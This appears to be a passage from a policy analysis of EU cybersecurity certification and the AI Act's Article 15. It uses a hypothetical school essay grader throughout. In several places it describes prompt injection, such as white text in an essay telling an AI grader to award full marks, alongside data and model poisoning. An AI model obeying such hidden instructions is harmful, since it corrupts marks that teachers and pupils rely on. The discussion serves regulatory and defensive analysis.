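- **BC 5701**, from the Dutch company Brand Compliance, is open to controllers and processors.

The EDPB issued its opinions on the last two as European seals in 2024. The other schemes are national. AUDITOR, for example, is a German scheme for cloud providers and might suit a company that offers a language model as an online service. Luxembourg's data protection authority owns the GDPR-CARPA scheme. According to the EDPB register, it excludes processing that specifically targets children under 16, so an essay grader for younger pupils would probably not qualify. None of these schemes is specifically for AI.

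The register lists schemes but not certificates, so it does not show how many companies are certified. The number of schemes is a poor measure of uptake, because a scheme owner needs approval before it can issue its first GDPR certificate and may never find many customers afterwards.

### Explanations for low and high uptake

Slow approval has certainly held certification back. The GDPR began to apply in May 2018, and the Board approved the first version of Europrivacy more than four years later. Eurosmart describes a review by all the national authorities within 30 days, followed by 8 to 14 weeks for the Board's opinion. Scheme owners may also have to rewrite their criteria. PPC Land's *European board requires 26 changes to German data privacy certification* reports that the Board found technical problems throughout one scheme, including references to criteria that no longer existed. Such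 errors can make an audit unreliable, so the strictness has a purpose, but it also makes it harder for owners to keep up with new attacks on AI.

Companies may also have easier alternatives to certification. According to InfoLawGroup's *Europe Just Activated a New Tool for Cross-Border Data Transfers* (2026), certification was only a theoretical basis for transfers until April 2026. For destinations that the Commission has not recognised as offering adequate protection, most companies use standard contractual clauses, which are ready-made contract terms from the Commission. A company that already uses these clauses has less reason to pay for a certification audit.

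Certification can also require more than the law does. Europrivacy requires every applicant to appoint a data protection officer, even where the GDPR would not. A small AI company might find this a heavy burden for a certificate that an authority can treat as one factor among many.

ECCP argues that companies should want a certificate anyway, because certification reduces the cost of checking business partners and helps controllers choose processors. ECCP has a commercial interest in saying so, but the argument is plausible for a company with many customers. The seller of the essay grader could show the same certificate to two hundred schools, where it might otherwise have to answer a security questionnaire from each.

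The 2026 changes could increase demand because the general Europrivacy seal is now open to companies outside the European Economic Area that offer goods or services to people inside it, a group that includes many foreign AI providers. These companies need a legal expert's report showing that local law does not prevent them from meeting their GDPR obligations, unless the Commission has recognised their country's data protection as adequate for the processing in question.

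Buyers will have to check which version of the criteria a Europrivacy certificate is based on. Certification bodies can complete pending applications under the 2022 criteria until the end of 2026, and those certificates remain valid for their full three years. Two companies may therefore hold valid certificates based on different criteria until the end of 2029.

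## Certification under the EU Cybersecurity Act

Unlike the GDPR, the Cybersecurity Act provides certificates for programs and models. It covers ICT products (hardware and software), ICT services, ICT processes (such as a company's way of developing software), and managed security services (security tasks that one company carries out for another). In principle, the seller of the essay grader could obtain one certificate for the program and show it to all two hundred schools.

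An AI system can be certified under the EU Cybersecurity Act only if the Commission has adopted a scheme that covers it. The Commission has adopted a scheme for ICT products, but that scheme has no requirements specific to AI.

### From request to certificate

The procedure usually starts when the Commission asks ENISA to prepare a draft, which the Act calls a candidate scheme. ENISA sets up an ad hoc working group of outside experts, and according to ENISA's *Voices of EU Cybersecurity Certification* (2025), this group drafts the scheme. ENISA must also consult interested companies and organisations. The European Cybersecurity Certification Group, made up of representatives of the national authorities, then gives an opinion, which ENISA must consider but need not follow.

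The finished draft scheme goes to the Commission, which can adopt it as an implementing act, a regulation that fills in the details of an existing law. A committee of member state representatives votes on it, rather than the European Parliament, so a scheme needs political support from national governments as well as agreement among engineers.

Drafting a certification scheme takes a lot of coordination. ENISA's *Consolidated Annual Activity Report 2025* (2026) lists 25 experts and 23 member states in the working group on digital identity wallets, which are apps for storing official identity documents. ENISA also handled 370 opinions from interested parties on the draft for 5G network equipment. It did all its certification work that year with the equivalent of fewer than eight full-time staff.

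Once a scheme is in force, a manufacturer can apply for a certificate. A testing laboratory examines the product, and a certification body decides on the basis of the laboratory's findings. A scheme can offer up to three assurance levels, and Article 52 of the Act sets the minimum examination for each:

| Assurance level | Risks it addresses | Minimum examination |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Known basic risks | A review of the technical documentation |
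| Substantial | Known risks, and attackers with limited skills and resources | A check for publicly known vulnerabilities, and tests of whether the security functions work correctly |
| High | State-of-the-art attacks by people with significant skills and resources | The same check, tests of security functions against the state of the art, and penetration tests |

At the basic level, a scheme may let manufacturers assess their own products. At the high level, the national cybersecurity certification authority issues the certificate itself or authorises another body to do so.

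An assurance level indicates how demanding a product's evaluation was. Under the Act's definition, it "as such does not measure the security" of the product. A laboratory could evaluate a product with few security functions at the high level and one with many at the basic level, and the first certificate would look more impressive.

The minimum examination also fits language models poorly. In conventional software, a publicly known vulnerability is usually a mistake in a particular version that the manufacturer can fix. Prompt injection is a publicly known weakness of language models in general, and no update removes it completely. Evaluators who applied the requirement literally might have to refuse every product that contains a language model. A scheme for AI would need to define what counts as a vulnerability and what degree of vulnerability an evaluator may accept.

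### What an evaluator does under EUCC

The scheme for ICT products, EUCC, is based on the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. Seventeen member states already used the standard, according to *Introducing EUCC* by Thales, a French electronics company that helped ENISA develop the scheme. The EUCC regulation requires evaluators to apply the Common Criteria together with the Common Evaluation Methodology, which explains how to carry out each check. Certificates are available only at the substantial and high levels.

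An evaluation begins with a security target, a document in which the applicant describes the product and its boundaries, the threats it should withstand, and the assumptions made about its environment, for instance that a school's system administrator is trustworthy. The applicant then lists the product's security functions, mostly from a catalogue in the Common Criteria. If the catalogue has nothing suitable, the applicant can define a new type of requirement.

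A protection profile is a reusable set of security requirements for a category of products, such as smart cards. An applicant who claims conformity with a profile must include its requirements in the security target, which makes competing products easier to compare. Without a profile, applicants have much more freedom to decide what the laboratory will test.

The laboratory's work then has four main parts:

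1. It checks whether the security target is complete and consistent, and whether the listed functions would counter the threats if they worked.
2. It studies the product's design, its manuals, and how the developer controls changes and delivers the product to customers. Higher levels require more detailed evidence.
3. It repeats some of the developer's tests and adds its own.
4. It looks for vulnerabilities and tries to exploit them.

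In the fourth part, evaluators work out how capable an attacker would have to be to succeed. They award points for the time, expertise, equipment, knowledge of the product and access to it that an attack requires. A product can pass with known weaknesses if only attackers stronger than those at the chosen level could exploit them. This scale could be useful for AI. A hidden instruction that a pupil finds in one afternoon with an ordinary laptop would score very few points, so it would count heavily against the essay grader.

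An essay might contain white text telling an AI grading program to award full marks. This weakness would count in the evaluation only if the security target covered it. The seller might claim that the program encrypts stored essays and that only a logged-in teacher can alter a recorded mark. The laboratory would test both claims thoroughly, but the white text breaks neither, because it does not expose stored essays or alter a mark after the program has awarded it. The program could therefore earn a certificate at the "high" assurance level and still give that essay full marks.

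Judged by the three tests for a clear baseline, EUCC does well on checking because laboratories follow a common method and a certification body reviews their work. How specific it is depends on the security target or protection profile. It is legally relevant because the AI Act gives such certificates a presumption of conformity, but a certificate with a conventional security target might cover very little of the Act's cybersecurity requirement.

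### Cost and uptake

The evaluations are slow and expensive. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document Evaluation* (2026) reports that before the Act, a Common Criteria certificate at the lowest level could take six months and cost €20,000. Higher levels could take up to two years and cost at least €500,000. Manufacturers also had to repeat the process for different countries. A smart electricity meter manufacturer could spend about €1 million on certification for three national markets.

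The Commission expected the Act to cut the cost of certifying smart meters by up to 80%. Most of that saving would come from using one certificate across the EU, which does little to speed up a single evaluation. If the essay grader needed an evaluation at a higher assurance level, the seller might retrain the model before the laboratory finished.

EUCC came into use on 27 February 2025. Six weeks later the French cybersecurity agency issued the first two certificates, one for a Thales smart card used in tachographs, which record how long lorry drivers spend at the wheel. According to ENISA's annual report, member states notified 16 laboratories and 8 certification bodies during 2025, and ENISA's website listed 16 certificates.

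Sixteen certificates is a small number for the whole EU, but the count covers only EUCC's first ten months. Some manufacturers still held certificates under an older agreement between national schemes, and ENISA plans to judge EUCC's uptake by how many of them switch to it.

ENISA's *Market of Cybersecurity Assessments 2021* (2026) tracks how many products and services were assessed between 2021 and 2025, and how many bodies assessed them, under national, private and European schemes. Published in August 2026, it is the first edition to include EUCC. It covers ICT products, cloud services, information security management systems and managed security services. AI systems are not a separate category, so any that are certified would be hard to identify in the totals.

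### Why the cloud scheme stalled

EUCC suits a program that schools install on their own computers. If the seller hosts the essay grader, a scheme for cloud services would fit better. ENISA has been working on one, called EUCS, but Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 Changes to the EU cybersecurity certification framework* (2026) reported in February 2026 that a final draft was still pending.

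Member states disagreed about how far certification should go beyond technical security to address strategic risks. Some of the proposed requirements concerned data localisation, meaning where a provider stores its customers' data, and sovereignty, meaning whether a foreign government could gain control over the data or the service.

Both positions have merit. Encryption and access controls may not protect pupils' essays if a foreign court can order the provider to hand them over, so a purely technical certificate could miss a risk that matters to a school. But a laboratory that is good at finding software flaws has no particular skill in judging who controls a company or which laws bind it. Requirements on ownership and jurisdiction could also shut foreign providers out of part of the market, so those providers and their governments had a strong reason to oppose them.

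The European Commission's *Evaluation of the European Union Agency for Cybersecurity (ENISA)* (2026) describes how this pressure from outside the EU turned a technical discussion among national authorities into a political one. The dispute lasted longer than expected. In a presentation of ENISA's work, Malatras (2025) called EUCS "close to delivery", but ENISA's report on 2025 records no progress.

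Schools would probably have learned little about the essay grader's model even if the EUCS had been finished. A certificate could show that the provider runs its servers securely, but unless the scheme also included requirements for AI, it would not show how the model responds to poisoned training data or hidden instructions.

### The Commission's evaluation of the framework

The same evaluation, published in January 2026, gives an unfavourable assessment of the certification framework as a whole. EUCC took 57 months from initiation to adoption, and the Commission found the approval procedure complex and the participants' responsibilities unclear. Differences between national schemes persisted, although the Act was meant to reduce them. The Commission considered the framework's relevance "more potential than practical".

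Some of the causes were outside the framework. The pandemic forced working groups to move their meetings online, which slowed them down. Smaller member states often lacked the staff and expertise to contribute as much as larger ones. Officials also struggled to turn technical drafts into legal texts, especially in fields such as 5G and cloud computing that lacked established standards.

The evaluation covers only the years up to 2023, so it could not assess any EUCC certificates. The staff document behind it reports gaps in the data on the uptake and effects of certification, and low participation by some of the groups consulted. The Commission also takes part in the process it was reviewing, and it published the results alongside its own proposal for a new law. These limits cast little doubt on the finding that the process was slow, because the adoption date alone establishes it.

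The Commission recommended clearer roles, realistic timetables, more stable staffing at ENISA and better technical preparation before drafting starts. Such preparation seems especially important for AI, because a scheme for language models would have to settle much of its evaluation method first. EUCC took almost five years even though it could build on a method that laboratories had used for years.

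### ENISA's study of certification for AI

There is no sign that the Commission had requested a scheme specifically for AI by December 2026, and it had not adopted one. Malatras's 2025 list of requested schemes does not include AI, and neither do the schemes in ENISA's latest annual report. ENISA's priorities for 2026 were first versions of the schemes for identity wallets and managed security services. The schemes had reached different stages:

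| Scheme | Subject | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| EUCC | ICT products | In use since February 2025 |
| EUCS | Cloud services | Final draft pending in February 2026 |
| EU5G NESAS | 5G network equipment | ENISA completed its draft in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission |
| EUDIW | Digital identity wallets | ENISA produced a first draft in 2025 |
| EUMSS | Managed security services | Consultation on a draft ended in September 2026 |

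The dates for the last scheme come from Digital Policy Alert's *European Union Agency for Cybersecurity opened consultation on draft cybersecurity certification scheme* (2026).

ENISA has examined whether certification could cover AI. Pascu (2025), in *AI and Cybersecurity*, presented preliminary results in January 2025. Pascu, a cybersecurity expert at ENISA, stressed that this was a feasibility study and not a scheme, and called the results encouraging. They listed five things that would have to happen first:

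- **Extend EUCC and EUCS.** EUCC would need new types of requirement for AI, and protection profiles that use them. EUCS would need similar additions, which Pascu called extension profiles. A profile for language models could, for example, oblige every applicant to include prompt injection in its security target.
- **Design products so that certificates can be combined.** The essay grader might contain one company's model and another company's program, and run on a third company's servers. Evaluators would need a way to reuse the results for each part and then examine how the parts work together.
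- **Write standards for organisations that cover threats to AI.** These could deal with matters such as how a company checks its training data, which an evaluator cannot easily judge from the finished product.
- **Develop evaluation standards for machine learning.** Laboratories need an agreed method if they are to reach similar results.
- **Produce guidelines on assessing the risks of particular AI systems.** A successful attack has different consequences in an essay grader and in a system that controls a power plant.

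The list makes good use of EUCC, which lets experts add requirements for a new product category without designing a new scheme. An AI profile could use the same laboratories and certification bodies. This approach might avoid another wait of several years for an implementing act.

Evaluation standards are probably the hardest item. Without them, a protection profile could require a grader to resist hidden instructions but let each laboratory choose which attacks to test. The GDPR criteria have the same gap.

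Pascu also named two difficulties that the five items do not obviously resolve. One was systems that developers retrain or that keep learning while in use. The other was how cybersecurity relates to other aspects of trustworthy AI. If the essay grader gives a weak essay a high mark, for example, the cause could be an attack or an inaccurate model, and a security evaluator would have to decide which errors the evaluation covers.

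AI systems also differ in their legal requirements, threats, expected performance and use of sensitive data, which is a reason not to apply a single set of detailed requirements to all of them. Several profiles under a common scheme would be more workable, although someone would have to write and maintain each one.

ENISA planned to publish the full study in the first quarter of 2025 and invite comments on it, but does not appear to have done so. Its annual report mentions no AI study in its account of certification work in 2025. The *Reports & Analysis* page on ENISA's certification website included the market study of August 2026 and reports on EUCC and the certification framework, but not the AI study. The January 2025 slides therefore remain the best public account of ENISA's findings, although they contain neither the supporting analysis nor any draft requirements.

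The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out another way to evaluate AI models. From 2027, the Commission will support an EU capacity for evaluating advanced general-purpose models, with cybersecurity as a compulsory subject. Evaluators will examine what the models can do and how well their providers limit serious risks, such as criminals using a model to carry out cyberattacks. This differs from testing whether an attacker can manipulate a particular AI system, such as a school's essay grader.

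The plan also specifies that this capacity will not be a conformity assessment body. Its evaluations can help providers comply with the AI Act but will not lead to certificates under the Cybersecurity Act. They might still give European evaluators experience that a later certification scheme could use.

### The proposed Cybersecurity Act 2

In January 2026, the European Commission proposed replacing the 2019 Act. It lists the stalled implementation of the certification framework as one of the four problems it wants to solve, and promises faster development of schemes, more predictable procedures and better maintenance of schemes after adoption. Certification would remain voluntary.

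Maintaining certification schemes is very important for AI because new attacks appear often. According to Agence Europe, the proposal would apply the same rules on maintenance, updates and periodic assessment to all schemes, and would let ENISA write technical specifications for a particular scheme. A specification could, for instance, list attacks that evaluators must try. The proposal does not itself create a scheme for AI, so its better procedure will be of little use to AI companies until someone starts such a scheme.

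The proposal would also separate technical security from the political questions that held up EUCS. It contains a new framework for non-technical supply chain risks, including the risk that a supplier is controlled by a country that poses cybersecurity concerns. If governments can deal with such suppliers under these rules, they may have less reason to write sovereignty requirements into a cloud certificate. This could make EUCS easier to finish, though governments might continue the dispute in the new framework.

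The largest change in scope would be to extend certification to entities, meaning companies and other organisations. A certificate could then cover an entity's "cyber posture", roughly how well it manages its cybersecurity as a whole. The Commission mainly wants to help organisations show that they comply with the NIS2 Directive, the EU law on cybersecurity in critical sectors such as energy, transport and health. Many of these organisations must meet several overlapping sets of rules, and one certificate could replace some of the separate checks.

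The Commission adds that cyber posture certification could make it easier to comply with other laws, such as the GDPR. Such a certificate would probably cover many of the measures in Article 32 of the GDPR. If the seller of the essay grader held one, an authority investigating a breach would have independent evidence about the seller's general security.

The legal effect would be limited, however. The Commission says that cyber posture certification would not affect other laws' "specific certification requirements". A cyber posture certificate would cover a whole organisation, whereas GDPR certification covers processing operations. The certificate would not count as an approved certification under Article 32(3) GDPR unless the legislator changes the GDPR or the authorities approve the scheme under it. The seller could still present it as ordinary evidence.

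A cyber posture certificate, like a management-system certificate, would reveal little about any one product. A cyber posture scheme could reduce this problem by requiring organisations that develop AI to test their models against specified attacks, but the Commission's explanation of the proposal does not mention such a requirement.

### Progress in the Council and Parliament

The proposal was still going through the legislative process in December 2026. According to the Council of the European Union's *Progress report* (May 2026), member states generally welcomed the changes to certification and its voluntary nature, but questioned some of the proposed deadlines and wanted a larger role in the process. Both positions could hinder the aim of producing schemes faster, since the Commission, in its evaluation, attributed much of the delay to complex approval procedures.

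Twenty member states sent written comments on the certification chapter. Cyprus, which chaired the Council's meetings in the first half of 2026, planned to present a compromise text on it in early June, and Ireland was to continue the work from July.

The supply-chain rules are more controversial. Jones Day's *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States’ Concerns Over EU Competence* (2026) describes doubts about whether the EU has the power to let the Commission exclude high-risk suppliers, because national security is a matter for the member states. Several governments have asked the Council's lawyers to examine the proposal's legal basis. Because the same proposal covers certification, a dispute over suppliers could delay certification rules that most governments support.

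The European Parliament's industry committee is responsible for the proposal, and Markéta Gregorová of the Greens/EFA group leads the work on it. Tar and Newman (2026) reported in *EU lawmakers plan early 2027 vote on strengthening cybersecurity framework* that the provisional timetable has a committee vote in January 2027 and a full Parliament vote in March. Parliament and the Council must then agree on the same text before it can become law. Until then, the 2019 Act continues to apply, and the Commission could already use it to request a scheme for AI.

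## The AI Act's cybersecurity requirement and the ways to be presumed compliant

Unlike the GDPR and the Cybersecurity Act, Article 15 of the EU's AI Act names attacks on AI models and requires providers of high-risk AI systems to defend against them. This duty applies even if the provider never handles personal data. The seller of the essay grader therefore cannot leave the model's security to the schools that use it.

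The Act also gives providers four ways to have a system treated as meeting all or part of the cybersecurity requirement. In December 2026, none of them included a ready-made list of defences against the attacks that Article 15 names.

### What Article 15 requires

Article 15(1) requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's lifecycle. Accuracy is how often the system is right. Robustness, in Article 15(4), means coping with errors, faults and inconsistencies, such as a badly scanned essay. Cybersecurity, in Article 15(5), means resisting people who try to exploit the system's weaknesses.

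Robustness and cybersecurity are hard to separate in an AI system. If an essay-grading model passes a failing essay after a few words are replaced with synonyms, it has the same weakness whether the pupil chose the synonyms to deceive it or simply liked them. Nolte and colleagues identify legal challenges and shortcomings in the provisions on both, and interpret both as requiring resilience against disruptions of performance. The distinction still matters in practice because certificates under the Cybersecurity Act and compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act count only towards cybersecurity. A provider that relies on them must still show separately that its system is accurate and robust.

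Article 15(5) requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The provider's technical solutions must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". "Where appropriate", they must also include measures against data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and "model flaws".

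The article resembles the GDPR's security rule in some respects and is more specific in others:

| | Article 32 of the GDPR | Article 15(5) of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Controllers and processors | Providers of high-risk AI systems |
| What the rule protects | Personal data | Mainly the system's use, outputs and performance |
| Level of security | "Appropriate to the risk" | "Appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks" |
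| Named dangers | Destruction, loss, alteration, disclosure of or access to data | Particular attacks on AI models |
| Named measures | Encryption, pseudonymisation, recovery, regular testing | No techniques, but measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks |
| Cost | A factor in choosing measures | Not mentioned |

The state of the art is relevant under both laws. Article 8 of the AI Act requires providers to take it into account when meeting any of the requirements for high-risk systems.

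Because the AI Act names specific attacks, a provider must deal with each one or explain why it is irrelevant, whereas an applicant for a Europrivacy certificate might pass with a risk assessment that ignores attacks on models. The Act also requires measures to detect and respond to attacks, not just prevent them. A filter that removes white text from essays helps prevent attacks, but the seller of the grader also needs a way to notice when a pupil has got past the filter and a way to correct the mark.

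Other parts of the article are as open-ended as the GDPR. A provider may decide that a listed attack requires no measures, for instance because the provider trained the grader once, on its own archive, and outsiders had no chance to poison the data. An authority might disagree, and the article provides no test for settling the matter. It also does not specify how many attacks to try or what failure rate is acceptable. Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy, robustness and other performance metrics, but does not mention cybersecurity.

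### Attacks that fit the wording badly

Article 15(5) probably covers prompt injection, though it doesn't name it, because its list of attacks is not exhaustive and it describes adversarial examples as inputs designed to cause the model to make a mistake. A line of white text instructing an AI grader to award full marks fits that description well.

The list includes confidentiality attacks, but they fit poorly with the general duty. An outsider who gets the grader to repeat a former pupil's essay has not altered the system's use or performance, and has altered its outputs only in the sense that any question does. A provider could argue that the general duty does not cover such attacks, but relying on this argument would be unwise because the same paragraph names them.

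The phrase "unauthorised third parties" is also ambiguous. A pupil who may log in and use the essay grader's feedback chat is, in one sense, authorised. The more sensible reading is that the pupil is still unauthorised to change a mark or see the marking guide, because otherwise the article would not cover most of the people who have a motive to attack the grader.

"Model flaws" is the vaguest entry because the article does not define it. It could mean only weaknesses that an attacker can exploit, or almost any defect in a model. The first reading fits better because the paragraph is about attackers, and it leaves ordinary mistakes to the rules on accuracy and robustness.

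### Harmonised standards and common specifications

Under Article 40, compliance with harmonised standards creates a presumption of conformity. The relevant cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282 from CEN and CENELEC, is still a draft and creates no presumption yet.

A standard would need to address AI directly to cover all of Article 15(5). The JRC researchers expect existing standards, such as the ISO/IEC 27000 family on information security, to be most useful for the computers and networks an AI system runs on. Poisoning, evasion and confidentiality attacks need their own provisions. The researchers also want security objectives set mainly for the whole system, because defences built into a model or dataset may not be fully effective.

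For the essay grader, such an objective might be that no mark enters a pupil's record until a teacher has confirmed it and seen a warning about any hidden text. The system could meet this objective even if the model still obeyed some hidden instructions. Developers can realistically achieve such an objective, and an outsider can check whether they have. This approach works less well for systems that act without a person confirming each step.

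The Digital Omnibus on AI, the EU's 2026 amending law, also requires the Commission to ask the standards organisations for documents that help companies comply with the AI Act and other product laws at the same time. According to the recitals, these documents should build on harmonised standards already in the Official Journal, so they will presumably come later than the cybersecurity standard.

Article 41 lets the Commission write technical requirements itself, called common specifications, as a fallback for harmonised standards. It can adopt them as an implementing act if, for example, the standards organisations refuse its request or miss the deadline. A provider that follows them gets the same presumption of conformity as one that follows a harmonised standard. A provider that does not follow them must justify that its own solutions are at least equivalent, so in practice common specifications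 leave less freedom than a standard does.

The Commission may adopt common specifications only if it does not expect a suitable standard within a reasonable period. That is hard to argue while a draft standard is out for comment. The Omnibus recitals of July 2026 cite delays to standards, common specifications and other compliance aids as justification for postponing the high-risk duties.

The Commission will also issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15. These could clarify what "where appropriate" or "model flaws" means, but would not create a presumption of conformity.

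### Certificates under the Cybersecurity Act

Under Article 42(2), a system certified under a scheme such as EUCC is presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirement. According to the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 42* page, this presumption applies only "in so far as" the certificate covers that requirement.

With a conventional security target, the seller itself would therefore still have to prove the grader's defences against poisoned training data and hidden instructions. An authority would need to read the security target, because the words "EUCC certified" on a brochure would not show where the presumption ends.

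Article 42(2) also accepts a "statement of conformity", which a manufacturer issues after assessing its own product. EUCC does not allow such statements. If a future scheme for AI did, a provider could be presumed compliant without any outside examination. Its drafters should consider whether a company's own tests for poisoning or evasion are enough to justify that presumption.

### The Cyber Resilience Act's three conditions

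The Digital Omnibus added another route in Article 42(3). It applies to high-risk AI systems that are also products under the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, as the grader would be if schools installed it on their own computers. If such a system meets the conditions in Article 12(1) of that Act, the AI Act treats it as complying with the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15.

There are three conditions:

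1. The product meets the security requirements in Part I of Annex I to the Cyber Resilience Act.
2. The manufacturer's processes for handling vulnerabilities meet the requirements in Part II.
3. The EU declaration of conformity, the manufacturer's signed statement that its product meets the law, demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 of the AI Act requires.

Article 42(3) repeats a rule that has been in the Cyber Resilience Act since 2024. According to the recitals of the Omnibus, the legislator repeated it in the AI Act to make it more visible, and the relationship between the two laws should stay the same.

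The wording "deemed to comply" seems stronger than a presumption, which an authority can rebut. When a law deems a system compliant, an authority usually can't rebut that, so a dispute would be about whether the system met the conditions for being deemed compliant.

The third condition is therefore very important, and it is close to circular. To be treated as compliant with Article 15, the manufacturer must demonstrate the protection that Article 15 requires. On a narrow reading, a product with no defence against poisoning might meet every requirement in Annex I, and so satisfy the first two conditions, but still fail the third.

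The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) reads the relationship more generously. It describes the cybersecurity requirement as fulfilled if a product complies with Annex I, and argues that the Cyber Resilience Act gives technical content to a term the AI Act left open. This is a fair account of conventional security, but it is convincing for the whole route to presumed compliance only if the third condition adds nothing, and the legislator is unlikely to have included a condition that has no effect.

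The recitals differ slightly from the articles. According to the European Commission's *Recital 77* page, the AI Act treats a system as compliant "in so far as" the declaration of conformity shows that it meets the requirements, which would allow partial compliance. Article 12(1) has no such words and seems to require the full level of protection. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that recitals in general are not binding on their own, but that courts and authorities read the articles in light of them.

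It is also unclear how a declaration can "demonstrate" anything about an AI model. The template in the Cyber Resilience Act has entries for the product's name, the manufacturer's details, a statement of conformity, references to any standards used and additional information, but none specifically for Article 15 of the AI Act. The evidence would be in the technical documentation, which must contain the risk assessment and test reports. A cautious seller would mention Article 15 in the declaration and refer to the tests that support the claim.

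The Commission's guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act may not settle these points. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) reports that the Commission adopted the guidance on 27 July 2026, that it is not legally binding, and that part of it covers how the Cyber Resilience Act interacts with other EU laws. When the guidance was still a draft, Product Compliance Institute's *Draft Commission guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) noted that the Commission might later issue separate material on the interaction with the AI Act.

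### Whether the conditions reach poisoning and evasion

Annex I of the Cyber Resilience Act does not name any attack specific to AI. Part I begins by requiring "an appropriate level of cybersecurity based on the risks". The GDPR and the AI Act also use the open-ended word "appropriate". Part I then lists more specific requirements, including secure default settings, access controls, protection of data against unauthorised changes, and logs of relevant activity. These requirements apply where the manufacturer's risk assessment shows they are relevant.

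Part II covers how the manufacturer handles vulnerabilities. The manufacturer must keep an inventory of the product's software components, test the product regularly, fix vulnerabilities without delay and publish information about those it has fixed. It must do this for at least five years, unless customers will use the product for less time. An auditor could check much of this from records.

The requirements reach the attacks on AI models unevenly.

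**Data poisoning.** Part I protects data against changes the user has not authorised. This would cover an intruder who alters marks in the grader's database. It fits less well if a teacher submits weak essays with top marks through the normal channel, because nobody has tampered with stored data. Training data that never leave the seller's computers may not be part of the product, although the Act also requires secure development.

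**Model poisoning.** Manufacturers must exercise due diligence when they use third-party components, including free and open-source ones. A manufacturer that downloads a pre-trained model would have to take some care over its origin. The Act does not specify how to examine a model for hidden behaviour, and listing the model in an inventory would not reveal such behaviour.

**Evasion and prompt injection.** Products must reach the market without "known exploitable vulnerabilities", meaning those that an adversary could effectively use under practical conditions. Prompt injection seems to meet that definition, since a pupil with a laptop can do it by hiding instructions in white text. Taken literally, the rule might keep most products with a language model off the market, and the Cybersecurity Act's check for known vulnerabilities might likewise prevent their certification.

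According to the recitals, a manufacturer can justify not applying a requirement that is incompatible with the nature of its product, but it must then address the risk by other means, such as limiting the product to trusted environments or warning users. The seller of a grader would struggle to limit it to trusted pupils. It might instead keep marks provisional until a teacher had approved them, but it could not be sure that an authority would accept this.

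**Confidentiality attacks.** Part I requires manufacturers to protect the confidentiality of data that a product stores or processes, by encryption and other technical means. Encryption does not stop a model from repeating passages from its training data. "Other technical means" is broad enough to cover filters on the grader's answers or training methods that limit memorisation, but the phrase does not require either.

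The clearest link to AI is in the recitals of both laws, under which the manufacturer's risk assessment should cover data poisoning, adversarial attacks and other attempts by third parties to change how an AI system behaves. A manufacturer may combine this assessment with the one the AI Act requires in a single document. If the seller's assessment omitted poisoning, an authority could object that the seller had not applied Annex I on the basis of the actual risks, and that the declaration did not demonstrate the protection Article 15 requires.

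The conditions therefore cover poisoning and evasion, but mainly through the risk assessment and the link to Article 15. They do not specify which attacks the seller should run or when the seller can stop testing. The Cyber Resilience Act makes the baseline considerably clearer for an AI product's conventional security, but much less so for the model.

### The first Cyber Resilience Act standards

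Standards might fill part of this gap. The European standards organisations published the first standard supporting the Cyber Resilience Act on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. The announcement's link refers to two parts, EN 40000-1-1 and EN 40000-1-2. The standard sets out general principles for managing a product's cybersecurity from design to decommissioning. The Commission requested the wider set of standards in February 2025, and more than 30 are in preparation.

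The Commission describes the new standard as a tool that helps manufacturers make their work more systematic and auditable. The seller of an essay grader could usefully follow the same process for both the program and its model. But the standard's principles apply to products as different as door locks and password managers, so they are unlikely to specify how many poisoned essays a grader must withstand.

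More detailed standards will cover particular kinds of product. Poireault (2026), in *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA*, reported in August that ETSI had sent out 17 drafts for comment and expected final versions by December. The drafts list minimum security features for products such as operating systems, browsers, routers, firewalls and internet-connected toys, but none is specifically for AI systems. Several drafts require modern cryptography, secure default settings and an inventory of software components.

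The Commission's announcement does not mention a reference in the Official Journal, so the new standard may not yet create any presumption of conformity. Even with such a reference, a Cyber Resilience Act standard would create a presumption only for that Act's own requirements, which would help the seller with the first two conditions of Article 12(1). The seller would still need separate evidence for the third condition unless the standard also covered the attacks listed in Article 15.

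The four routes compare as follows:

| Route | Legal effect for Article 15 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard (Article 40) | Presumption, as far as the standard covers cybersecurity | Cybersecurity standard in draft |
| Common specification (Article 41) | Presumption, as far as the specification covers cybersecurity | Among the delayed aids listed in July |
| Cybersecurity Act certificate (Article 42(2)) | Presumption, as far as the certificate covers cybersecurity | EUCC in use, without requirements specific to AI |
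| Cyber Resilience Act (Article 42(3)) | System treated as compliant if it meets three conditions | Most duties not yet applicable |

All four are optional. Until a suitable standard exists, a provider will in any case have to use its own risk assessment, design choices and test results to show that it meets the requirement on attacks against its model.

### When a provider may assess itself

Most providers of high-risk systems for the listed uses do not need an outside examiner. The European Commission's *Article 43* page shows that self-assessment, which the Act calls internal control, is the procedure for every listed area except biometrics. This includes education and employment, so the seller of the essay grader can assess its own product whether or not it follows a harmonised standard.

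Annex VI, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, lists the steps. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements. It examines its technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the essential requirements, including those on cybersecurity. It also checks the design and development process and the plans for monitoring the system after sale.

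If the provider of a biometric system, such as one that identifies people by their faces, has fully applied harmonised standards, or common specifications where these are available, it may choose between internal control and assessment by a notified body, an outside organisation authorised to carry out such checks. If suitable standards and specifications do not exist, it must use a notified body. The delay to the standards therefore means more outside scrutiny for face recognition, while the essay grader's seller assesses itself against a requirement that nobody has yet specified in detail.

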